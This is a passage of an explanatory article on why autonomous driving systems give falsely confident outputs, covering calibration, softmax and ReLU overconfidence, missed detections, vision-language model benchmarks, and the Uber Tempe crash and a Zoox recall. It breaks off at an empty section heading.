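# How autonomous driving systems fail to recognise their own uncertainty, and how testing exposes it

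## What does it mean for a driving system to know that it is uncertain?

An autonomous driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle with little or no help from a person. It uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is nearby and choose a path and a speed. Neural networks do much of this work. They learn from labelled examples, and since developers cannot collect an example of everything a car will meet, every network makes mistakes on the road. Safety therefore depends largely on whether the system can detect a mistake in time to slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

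Here, a driving system "knows" that it is uncertain if it computes a signal that tends to rise when its output is wrong, and if the vehicle's behaviour changes in response. *False confidence* is a failure of this signal, in which the system gives a wrong output a high confidence score or misses an object without any warning.

### From the sensors to the brakes

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a review by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman of ways to catch errors in deep neural networks (DNNs) while the car is driving, divides the system into sensing, perception and control. If a person pushes a bicycle with bags on the handlebars across the road at dusk, sensing yields raw data: a dark smudge in the camera image, a loose cluster of lidar points from legs, wheels and bags, and a weak radar echo. Perception turns the data into a description of the road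 and the objects on it. It has to detect each object, classify it and locate it, and these steps can fail separately. The network may draw a box in the right place but wrongly label it "cyclist", or it may draw no box.

Tracking then joins the detections from successive frames into one object with a position, a speed and a history. Prediction extends that history a few seconds ahead. The forecast depends heavily on the object's label, because a pedestrian will probably keep walking across the lane while a cyclist will probably ride along it. The planner picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted motion, and low-level controllers convert the path into steering and brake commands. If the system predicts that a cyclist will ride along the edge of the lane, the planner may not brake.

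If each stage passes on only its best answer, the uncertainty is lost at the first hand-over, and the planner may receive no sign that the image was ambiguous. For this reason, Aravantinos and Schlicht argue in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that every component in the chain should output a probability distribution over results as well as a result. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out that each driving decision also affects later ones, so a misread pedestrian affects more than a single frame. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a similar real case from 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and the pedestrian died.

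An *end-to-end system* replaces most of this chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a path or directly to controls. This network does not have to produce a box, a label or a score for the person with the bicycle, so an engineer looking for the error may find only a path that runs too close to that person. Developers can also train the network to output an uncertainty estimate. However, according to *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), work on autonomous driving has mostly used such estimates after the prediction is complete, for instance to predict a crash or to detect that conditions have changed.

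### Who takes over

The value of a warning depends on who or what receives it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's usual vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2, the technology assists a driver, who must watch the road throughout. From Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

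*Fallback* is what happens when the system can no longer drive safely. At Level 2 the fallback is the driver, who may notice the person with the bicycle even if the car gives no sign of trouble. At Level 3 the user may look away but must take over on request; if nobody responds, SAE International describes a further measure such as stopping in the lane. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state by itself, and Yatbaz and colleagues describe how an alarm from a perception monitor could trigger that manoeuvre. Remote staff may also help driverless vehicles, and in August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026), an industry programme, published guidance on training them.

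A fallback that depends on the system requesting help fails when the system is wrongly confident. A Level 3 car that has mislabelled the person with the bicycle with a high confidence score does not ask its user to take over, and a driverless car that makes the same error does not contact its remote assistant. A Level 2 driver can intervene without a request, but only while watching the road. The design assumes this attention but does not guarantee it. SAE defines its levels by the role the design expects a person to play, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver.

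Most owners of new cars with automation will be in that position for some time. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading while BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. Until recently, the German Level 3 systems were limited to approved German motorways, in good weather, at up to 60 km/h.

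### Scores and calibration

A classifier computes a raw number for each class on its list and converts these numbers into shares that sum to one. The usual conversion, softmax, divides the exponential of each raw number by the sum of all the exponentials. If the person with the bicycle yields 2.0 for "pedestrian", 1.5 for "cyclist" and 0 for "vehicle", the shares are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The largest, 0.57, is the *confidence score*, but the calculation does not guarantee that the classifier has a 57% chance of being right. Aravantinos and Schlicht call one minus the confidence score the most naive estimate of uncertainty.

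Whether it is one is a question of *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They found that the image classifiers of the day were often much more confident than accurate. That result has aged, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some newer families of network to be both accurate and well calibrated. The definition still holds, and so does the usual measure built on it, *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort n predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin Bₘ, take the gap between the share of correct answers, acc(Bₘ), and the average confidence, conf(Bₘ). Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions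 in it, |Bₘ|:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a detector reports 100 objects at 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.20 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one, and each bin holds half of the detections:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The average understates the problem because all of the error is in the high-confidence bin, where a planner is most likely to rely on the detector's output. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.20. Averages can hide differences across the image too. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that a detector's calibration error grew towards the image boundaries, where a person stepping off the kerb often first comes into view.

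A second limitation is that a detector can be perfectly calibrated even if its scores don't help tell right detections from wrong ones. In the example, 130 of the 200 detections are right, so a detector that gave every one of them a score of 0.65 would have an ECE of exactly zero. Calibration is a property of groups of detections. To act on a particular object, the system also needs scores that differ between its right and wrong detections.

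An object detector can report an object that is not there or miss one that is. As *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) explains, calibration for detectors compares confidence with precision, the share of reported objects that are correct. Missed objects do not enter this calculation, so failing to detect the person with the bicycle would not change the ECE.

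### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the input itself. At dusk, when bags hide a bicycle's pedals, the camera image may not contain enough detail to tell a person walking beside the bicycle from a person riding it, and more training images would not supply the missing detail. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned. If the training data held thousands of riders and almost nobody pushing a loaded bicycle, more examples of people pushing loaded bicycles could reduce this uncertainty.

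The boundary between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variation may fall on either side depending on the model and the features it receives. At dusk, for example, a system that has only a camera cannot recover the missing detail, but if the system also has lidar, a better-trained model could resolve some of it.

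The distinction matters in practice because a standard network with fixed weights can capture only aleatoric uncertainty, as Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) note in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*. Its score may fall when the image is blurred but stay high when the object is unfamiliar, largely because of how networks are trained. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires an additional method, such as running several networks and measuring how much they disagree.

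An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data the model was trained on, such as a bicycle carrying a mattress if no training image showed anything similar. Yatbaz and colleagues distinguish this from a sensor fault, where hardware or weather has spoiled the data. It also differs from leaving the operational design domain. A car may encounter the bicycle while every formal condition for driving is met, including an approved road, fine weather and a permitted speed. Conversely, heavy snow may lie outside the design domain of a car whose training data contained plenty of it.

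### Right or wrong, confident or unsure

Krishnan and Tickoo sort a model's answers by whether each answer is right and whether its uncertainty is below a chosen threshold. The table below applies this to the person with the bicycle.

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "Pedestrian" at 0.95; the car slows in good time | "Pedestrian" at 0.45; the car slows earlier or more than it needs to |
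| **Wrong** | "Cyclist" at 0.95; the car plans around a rider who does not exist | "Cyclist" at 0.45; the planner can still slow down or start a fallback |

An accuracy test counts right and wrong answers and ignores how confident the system was in each. Suppose two detectors each get 900 of 1,000 objects right, and one gives low confidence scores to 80 of its 100 errors while the other does so for only 10. Both are 90% accurate, but the first leaves 20 confident errors for the planner to act on and the second leaves 90. Confident errors are the dangerous ones because the rest of the system gets no signal to be careful. Low confidence in right answers is also a problem because it causes needless braking, and a system that gives everything a low score is useless as a driver.

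*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of estimating uncertainty for CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, on the driving dataset nuScenes. A box counted as uncertain if its estimated uncertainty was above average. Depending on the method and the definition of error, between 9% and 40% of the inaccurate boxes were classed as uncertain. The rest, at least 60%, were classed as certain and so fell into the dangerous cell. A different threshold would change these figures, and they describe only one detector.

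The same experiment shows how a summary figure can mislead. Krishnan and Tickoo's own measure is the share of predictions that are either right and confident or wrong and unsure. With errors judged by how far the predicted and true boxes overlap, the method that flagged only 9% of the inaccurate boxes scored 0.87 on this measure, while the method that flagged 40% scored 0.62. Most boxes are accurate, so a method that rarely flags any box can score well by being confident about the accurate ones. The share of errors flagged is more useful for safety. Aravantinos and Schlicht make a similar argument from safety engineering, where this share is called *diagnostic coverage*. They doubt that anyone can say what a given uncertainty value means in reality, and propose counting how many faults it catches.

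The table leaves out missed objects, because it sorts answers and a missed object produces none. Detectors discard candidate boxes that score below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the person with the bicycle scores 0.35, the planner receives an empty road, with no record of the discarded box. Lowering the threshold brings the box back, along with many false ones. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off with a general-purpose camera detector. A threshold set to miss at most 20% of objects in clear-day images missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering it enough to get back to 20% brought between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. The project is unfinished and the detector was not built for driving, so the results are weak evidence about any commercial vehicle, but they show that a threshold that works in daylight can fail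 at night with no change in the network.

Developers try to provoke such failures before a car reaches the public, using three kinds of tests. *Adversarial testing* searches for changes to what the sensors or the planner receive, such as a pattern on the cyclist's bag, that make the system fail. *Fault injection* disrupts the machine itself, for example by freezing a camera frame or delaying a lidar message, to see how the system responds. *Edge-case testing* puts the car in rare situations, such as meeting the loaded bicycle at dusk. In all three, testers have to record scores and alarms along with the outcome, because a collision in a simulator looks the same whether or not the system had flagged its own error.

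## Why does a neural network give a confident answer to an ambiguous or unfamiliar scene?

A classifier's confidence depends only on its raw scores, which softmax converts into shares that add up to 1, so a wrong answer gets high confidence when its raw score is well above the rest. This happens partly because softmax cannot represent every kind of doubt and partly because training tends to drive the raw scores apart. The structure of common networks can make overconfidence worse when a scene is unlike the training data.

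### No place for "none of these"

With K classes and raw scores z₁ to z_K, softmax gives class i the share

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose an image of the person with the bicycle yields raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "vehicle". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the first makes up 0.94 of their sum. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises that share to 0.997. The image and the order of the classes are the same, so the higher share reflects no new evidence. The formula does not tie the size of the raw scores to how often the network is right.

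The softmax shares also depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so they don't reflect how low the scores are. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the shares unchanged. A network might compute such low scores for an object that fits none of its classes, yet the output would still be "pedestrian" at 0.94. Since the shares must sum to one, the largest of the three can never fall below a third.

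This makes softmax better suited to ambiguous objects than to unfamiliar ones. If an image could show either a pedestrian or a cyclist, similar raw scores for the two classes produce similar probabilities, such as the 0.57 and 0.35 in the earlier example. For a horse or a fallen road sign, the network still has to divide all the probability among pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle.

Some networks, including many object detectors, instead use a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts each raw score separately, so every class can score low at once. When that happens, a detector usually reports no object, which means it can miss one that is really there.

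### Training on single labels

Softmax can represent ambiguity between known classes, but only if training leaves their raw scores close together. During training, developers show the network labelled images and adjust its weights to reduce a *loss*. The usual loss for one image is −log p, where p is the share for the correct class. An annotator who is unsure about a dusk image still has to pick one label, so the training data contain "pedestrian" but do not record the doubt. At a share of 0.94 the loss is 0.066, and doubling the raw scores reduces it to 0.003, so training favours the larger scores. Because softmax never quite reaches 1, increasing the scores further can always reduce the loss.

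The same loss also penalises confident errors. If the correct label were "cyclist", doubling the raw scores would raise the loss from 3.1 to 6.0. Guo and colleagues note that the average loss is lowest when the shares match the true frequencies of the classes, so with unlimited data this penalty would keep the scores accurate. But a large network can learn to classify almost every training image correctly, which leaves hardly any errors to penalise. Higher confidence then reduces the loss further. The network gives similarly high scores to new images, some of which it misclassifies.

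Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them rose. It was picking the right class more often, but its confidence scores had become worse estimates of the chance of being right. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.127, compared with 0.049 for a five-layer network of a 1990s design that made more mistakes.

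In the same experiments, calibration error grew as the networks became deeper or wider. It shrank with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept shrinking well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Large weights tend to produce large raw scores, so the weight decay result fits the explanation, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

These results come from the networks of 2017. Some newer families were later found to be both accurate and well calibrated, so a large, accurate network need not be overconfident on familiar data. This advantage is less secure on unfamiliar data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that some models seemed to become better calibrated as conditions changed, but only because their initial underconfidence offset a general tendency towards overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Temperature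 scaling, which divides all raw scores by one constant, removes this initial bias. After this correction, calibration error rose under changed conditions for every model in the study.

### Far from the training data

There is also a mathematical reason to expect high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Many networks use the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence in some class as close to 1 as one likes.

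The proof uses the fact that each ReLU has two straight pieces. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards along a straight line. It can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the raw score for each class k is bₖα + aₖ. The lead of the class with the largest slope bₖ grows without limit, so its softmax share approaches 1.

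Suppose that in this last region, ignoring constants and other classes, the raw score for "pedestrian" grows by 2 for each unit of α and the score for "cyclist" by 1.5. "Pedestrian" then leads by 0.5α, and softmax gives it a probability of 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. No training example lies near these inputs, so the data don't justify the slopes or the resulting confidence.

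The theorem holds under the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a region. Dividing the raw scores by a constant, as temperature scaling does, only delays the rise in confidence. But the result is specific to this kind of network. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from all of those examples.

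Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a camera image cannot move outwards without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested what happens within the permitted range by scaling up random noise until ordinary networks classified it with 99.9% confidence, then bringing the pixel values back into range. For each of the four image datasets used for training, the networks still classified at least 98.7% of the resulting noise images with more than 95% confidence.

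Real but unfamiliar pictures had a weaker effect. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new images of those classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. This drop was too small for confidence to reliably filter out unfamiliar images. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. These results are a better guide to road scenes than the theorem, since a strange object on a road is still part of an ordinary camera image.

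A neural network can be highly confident about an image that contains no recognisable object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) altered images at random and kept every change that raised a network's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced images resembling television static that a network that recognises handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool. Changing single pixels gave a median confidence of about 22% after 20,000 rounds, but searching through regular, repeating patterns gave 88% after 5,000.

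Many of these patterns included a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". A network can distinguish baseballs from the other 999 classes by a feature that only baseballs have, without detecting the rest of the ball. Similarly, two wheels and a frame might be enough for "cyclist", even if nobody is riding. The patterns came from a deliberate search, as in adversarial testing, and a car is unlikely to encounter one by chance.

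In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on pedestrians, cars and cyclists cropped from two driving datasets, KITTI and Lyft Level 5. They then tested it on objects from classes left out of training, including vans, trucks, buses, trees, lampposts and seated people. Ideally, the classifier would have given each of its three classes a score of one third. Instead, its top score averaged 0.98 on KITTI camera images and 0.996 on Lyft camera images, with nearly identical results for lidar. Its scores were lower when it mistook one of its three trained classes for another, averaging between 0.85 and 0.94. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject most of those mistakes would probably still have accepted most of the unfamiliar objects.

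The figures overstate the danger, because well over 90% of the unfamiliar objects in both datasets were vehicles such as vans and trucks, and mistaking a van for a car would often make little difference to how a planner responds. The KITTI test included only 45 trees and lampposts, too few to affect the average much. The experiment shows that softmax gives no warning when an object belongs to a new class that resembles a known one, but it is weaker evidence about objects that look like nothing in the training data.

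### Misses that leave no score

The classifier in that experiment received an object already cut out of the scene. A detector has to find the object first, and most detectors can label a region as containing none of their classes. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one, with "background" as an extra class. DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, has a similar "no object" class.

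In training, "background" covers every region without a labelled object. It groups road surface, sky and walls with any object for which the annotators had no class. If mattresses appear unlabelled in the training images, the detector learns to treat them as background. It may do the same with an object that never appeared in training, if the object resembles no labelled class. The detector can then assign a high "background" score to a region that contains an obstacle. The planner never receives that score, because the detector passes on only the objects it reports.

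The detector can also drop an object because its score falls below the threshold, as in the earlier example of the discarded box. In one sense this is the opposite of overconfidence, since the network did compute a low score, but the detector doesn't pass that score to the planner.

The usual measures reveal little of this overconfidence, as a recent comparison shows. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Fog made almost no difference overall, but at night the standard accuracy measure for detectors fell by 50% to 63%.

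YOLO11m was the most accurate of the five detectors in clear weather. It found 55% of the people in the test images by day but only 36% at night, when it missed about 530 of 829. Its precision for people barely changed, from 75% to 74%, and its calibration error across all classes fell from 0.021 to 0.014. By these two measures, which cover only the objects it reported and not the people it missed, the detector was as reliable at night as by day.

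The other two YOLO detectors also had calibration errors below 0.03 in every condition, which is evidence that unfamiliar conditions do not always produce overconfident detections. But the error rose for the remaining two detectors, from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR.

ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but not whether confidence was too high or too low. At night, between 6% and 35% of the objects DETR reported were correct, depending on the class. If its scores had all been too low, the gap could have been at most 0.35, because scores can't fall below zero. The gap of 0.58 must therefore come largely from scores that were too high, provided that both figures cover the same detections.

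DETR was also much less accurate than the others in clear weather, so this version may have been poorly trained, and the result is weak evidence about transformer-based detectors in general. The night scenes also came from a different dataset, so darkness was not the only change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions, reports that a detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and that this can vary with the class, the size of the object and the region of the image.

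Earlier work also suggests that detectors miss objects. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a version of Faster R-CNN, trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, mostly erred by missing objects at its chosen threshold. They also describe a study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, but its ability to locate objects still declined. Improving the scores of reported objects does not help the detector find the ones it missed.

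### From one label to one action

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if later parts of the system use it. Melotti and colleagues observe that decisions in most cases rely on the network's output, with no separate estimate of how reliable it is. The system can discard more information each time one part passes its output to the next.

Suppose the perception system gives the person with the bicycle a score of 0.57 for "cyclist" and 0.35 for "pedestrian". If it sends the tracker only the label "cyclist", every later stage treats the chance that the person is a pedestrian as zero.

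Tracking can then make the label look more certain than it was. Many trackers accept an object only after several detections in a row, to filter out random errors. But consecutive frames show the same person with the same bags in the same light, so an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next, and five matching labels may be little more reliable than one. If the errors were independent and one frame in ten were wrong, five consecutive errors would occur only once in 100,000 sequences.

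When a system cannot tell whether a person is a rider moving along the lane or a pedestrian crossing it, its prediction module may compute a path for each possibility and a probability for each path. If the module passes on only the more probable path, say the rider's, the planner keeps clear of a rider but makes no allowance for a pedestrian. Averaging the two paths would not help, because neither a rider nor a pedestrian is likely to follow the resulting diagonal path.

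Finally, the planner cannot postpone a decision, because it has to output a path and speed at every step, even if it only keeps the present speed. If it received the probabilities, it could compare how bad each possible mistake would be. Assume for simplicity that the car will hit the person if they are a pedestrian and it does not slow down. With a 0.35 probability that the person is a pedestrian, slowing down is worthwhile if a collision is more than about three times as bad as a short delay, so any sensible planner would slow down. A planner that receives only the label "cyclist" does not account for a possible pedestrian and may keep its speed.

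False confidence can have the same effect even when every stage passes on its probabilities. If the network had given "pedestrian" a probability of 0.003, the planner would slow the car only if it counted a collision as more than 300 times as bad as slowing down. Hitting a person may meet that threshold, but the car would still take far more risk than the evidence warranted.

Many trackers estimate how uncertain an object's position and speed are, and many prediction modules pass on several possible paths. However, an estimate of uncertainty in position doesn't show whether the object's label is uncertain, since a tracker can locate a person precisely and still predict a cyclist's motion for them. An end-to-end system doesn't pass on a label, but if it outputs only one path, whatever checks the result doesn't receive any alternatives the system computed along the way.

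### Models that can answer in words

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. Researchers and developers have begun using VLMs to interpret driving scenes and suggest what the car should do. VLMs could avoid some of the problems described above because their training data cover far more kinds of objects than a driving dataset does, and because they can answer "I cannot tell", an option that a three-class classifier lacks.

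Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested twelve models on a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked each model about driving scenes using normal images, images degraded in fifteen ways (such as darkness, fog, a blocked lens or lost frames), and completely black images. The table shows how often seven models correctly answered multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving. Each question had three options, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

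| Model | Correct with the image | Correct with a black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without a view of the road. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, which allowed a plausible guess, and "going ahead" is the right answer for most traffic. Accuracy in bad conditions alone could therefore make these models look robust when they may have been making little use of the image. People given the normal images scored 93%.

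The large drops in accuracy in the last three rows are in one way a better sign, because a model that relies on the image should do worse without it. Two of these models scored below chance, possibly because they often declined to choose. Accuracy alone does not show whether they did, because it counts a refusal the same as a wrong guess.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect damaged images. When a question mentioned the problem, such as by referring to a snowy day, accuracy fell for most models, and some replied that they could not determine the object's motion from the image. The models seldom raised the problem without such a prompt. When asked, LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of bad weather in more than 60% of cases, but its ability to detect the problem did not affect its answers about the road, which were "going ahead" under every kind of damage.

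DriveBench tested models that are now old, and some of its questions can be answered correctly by guessing. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) addresses both problems with a benchmark called DriveAnswer. Each question appears twice for the same scene, first with all the camera views and frames the model needs, then with some of them missing, although the remaining images are clear. For example, a model may need several frames to judge whether a car is moving, and if it receives too few, it should abstain. A model passes only if it answers correctly the first time and abstains the second.

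None of the five models reliably declined to answer when necessary evidence was missing. Gemma-4-12B, the most cautious, still answered in 30% of these cases, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered in 71%. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the questions about motion correctly when it had the evidence, but it passed both halves of the test for only 1% of them. It often marked the relevant vehicles correctly in the image, so locating an object and judging whether the images are sufficient to answer a question appear to be separate abilities.

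Nguyen and colleagues sharply reduced unsupported answers by training two of the models on similar pairs of questions, with "abstain" as the correct label when evidence was missing. After training, Gemma-4-12B answered without sufficient evidence in 0.4% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.7%. Both also gave more correct answers when the evidence was complete. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from what the models had learned rather than from a fixed limit of their design.

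It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to a car. The test scenes were new to the models, but they came from the same dataset as the training scenes and used the same types of question, so the models may have learned to recognise how evidence is left out in this benchmark. The questions also concern missing views and moments, which is a different problem from unfamiliar objects. The study included no large commercial models, and no model controlled a vehicle.

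## Has misplaced confidence caused crashes and recalls?

Official records link several crashes and recalls to wrong outputs that the system treated as correct, though they seldom show how confident the system was. The strength of this evidence depends on its source. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates accidents and publishes its findings on their causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigates suspected defects, which remain allegations until it reaches a conclusion. When a company recalls a vehicle or its software, it sends NHTSA its own description of the defect, which outside investigators may not have checked.

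### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo SUV was running Uber's experimental driving system, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The system then tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. The table is based on the data that Uber gave the investigators.

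| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
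| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's system predicted an object's path from its past positions and its "goal", meaning what an object of that kind would normally do in that place. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system stopped using an object's past positions whenever its label changed. At 4.2 seconds, the label changed to "vehicle", so the system had no history to use and predicted a stationary object. At 3.9 seconds, it had a little history and a lane to follow, so it predicted a vehicle driving along the next lane. Then the label changed again. The woman was walking across the road throughout, but with each change the system discarded the positions that would have shown this.

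The label "other" meant an unknown object and was the closest the system had to "I don't know", but it made the car less cautious. The system gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay still, so it ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either, because the system also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross the road only if it kept the same label long enough to measure the person's movement. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks.

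The published data contain labels but no confidence scores, so they do not show whether the system gave "vehicle" a score of 0.95 or 0.45. But the constant switching between labels was evidence that the system could not identify the object. Uber's software did not use that evidence to slow the car, which stayed at about 44 mph until it began to slow for a planned turn.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back from braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and gave the employee a chance to take over. It did not alert her when this second began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for hazards that did not exist. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its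 limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for the rate at which deceleration increased. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44.6 mph and braking as hard as these limits allow needs about 42 metres to stop. Uber's car was about 48 metres from the woman 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system was predicting that a bicycle would pass harmlessly along the next lane. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop, but one made a second later would have been too late.

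Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

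NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road because of her phone as the probable cause, not the software. It found that she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact if she had been paying attention. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, the woman's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In a separate finding, NTSB criticised Uber for not managing the risk from the system's known limits, including its inability to classify the woman and predict her path.

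After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and it removed the one-second delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to the NTSB, Uber said this version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is evidence that the crash was avoidable with the same sensors. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber's engineers had already studied this crash and had changed several things at once.

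### A wrong prediction in Las Vegas

In Tempe, the system made a wrong prediction because it had mislabelled what it detected, but a system can also identify an object correctly and be wrong about what it will do next. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Amazon-owned Zoox collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle will do, which the robotaxi may make above 40 mph.

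The problem arose when a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The robotaxi could predict with high confidence that the car would keep going, and plan its path accordingly. When the car stopped, the robotaxi might not have time to respond. A planner that also allowed for the car stopping could have slowed down until the driver's intention was clear.

The recall covered 270 vehicles, and Zoox had updated them all within nine days of the crash. Of the records discussed here, this filing most directly connects confidence to a collision. But it is Zoox's own account, and it doesn't give the probability the system assigned to its prediction. It also doesn't show whether the update made the system's confidence more accurate in general or only corrected its behaviour around driveways.

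### Moving off with a person under the car

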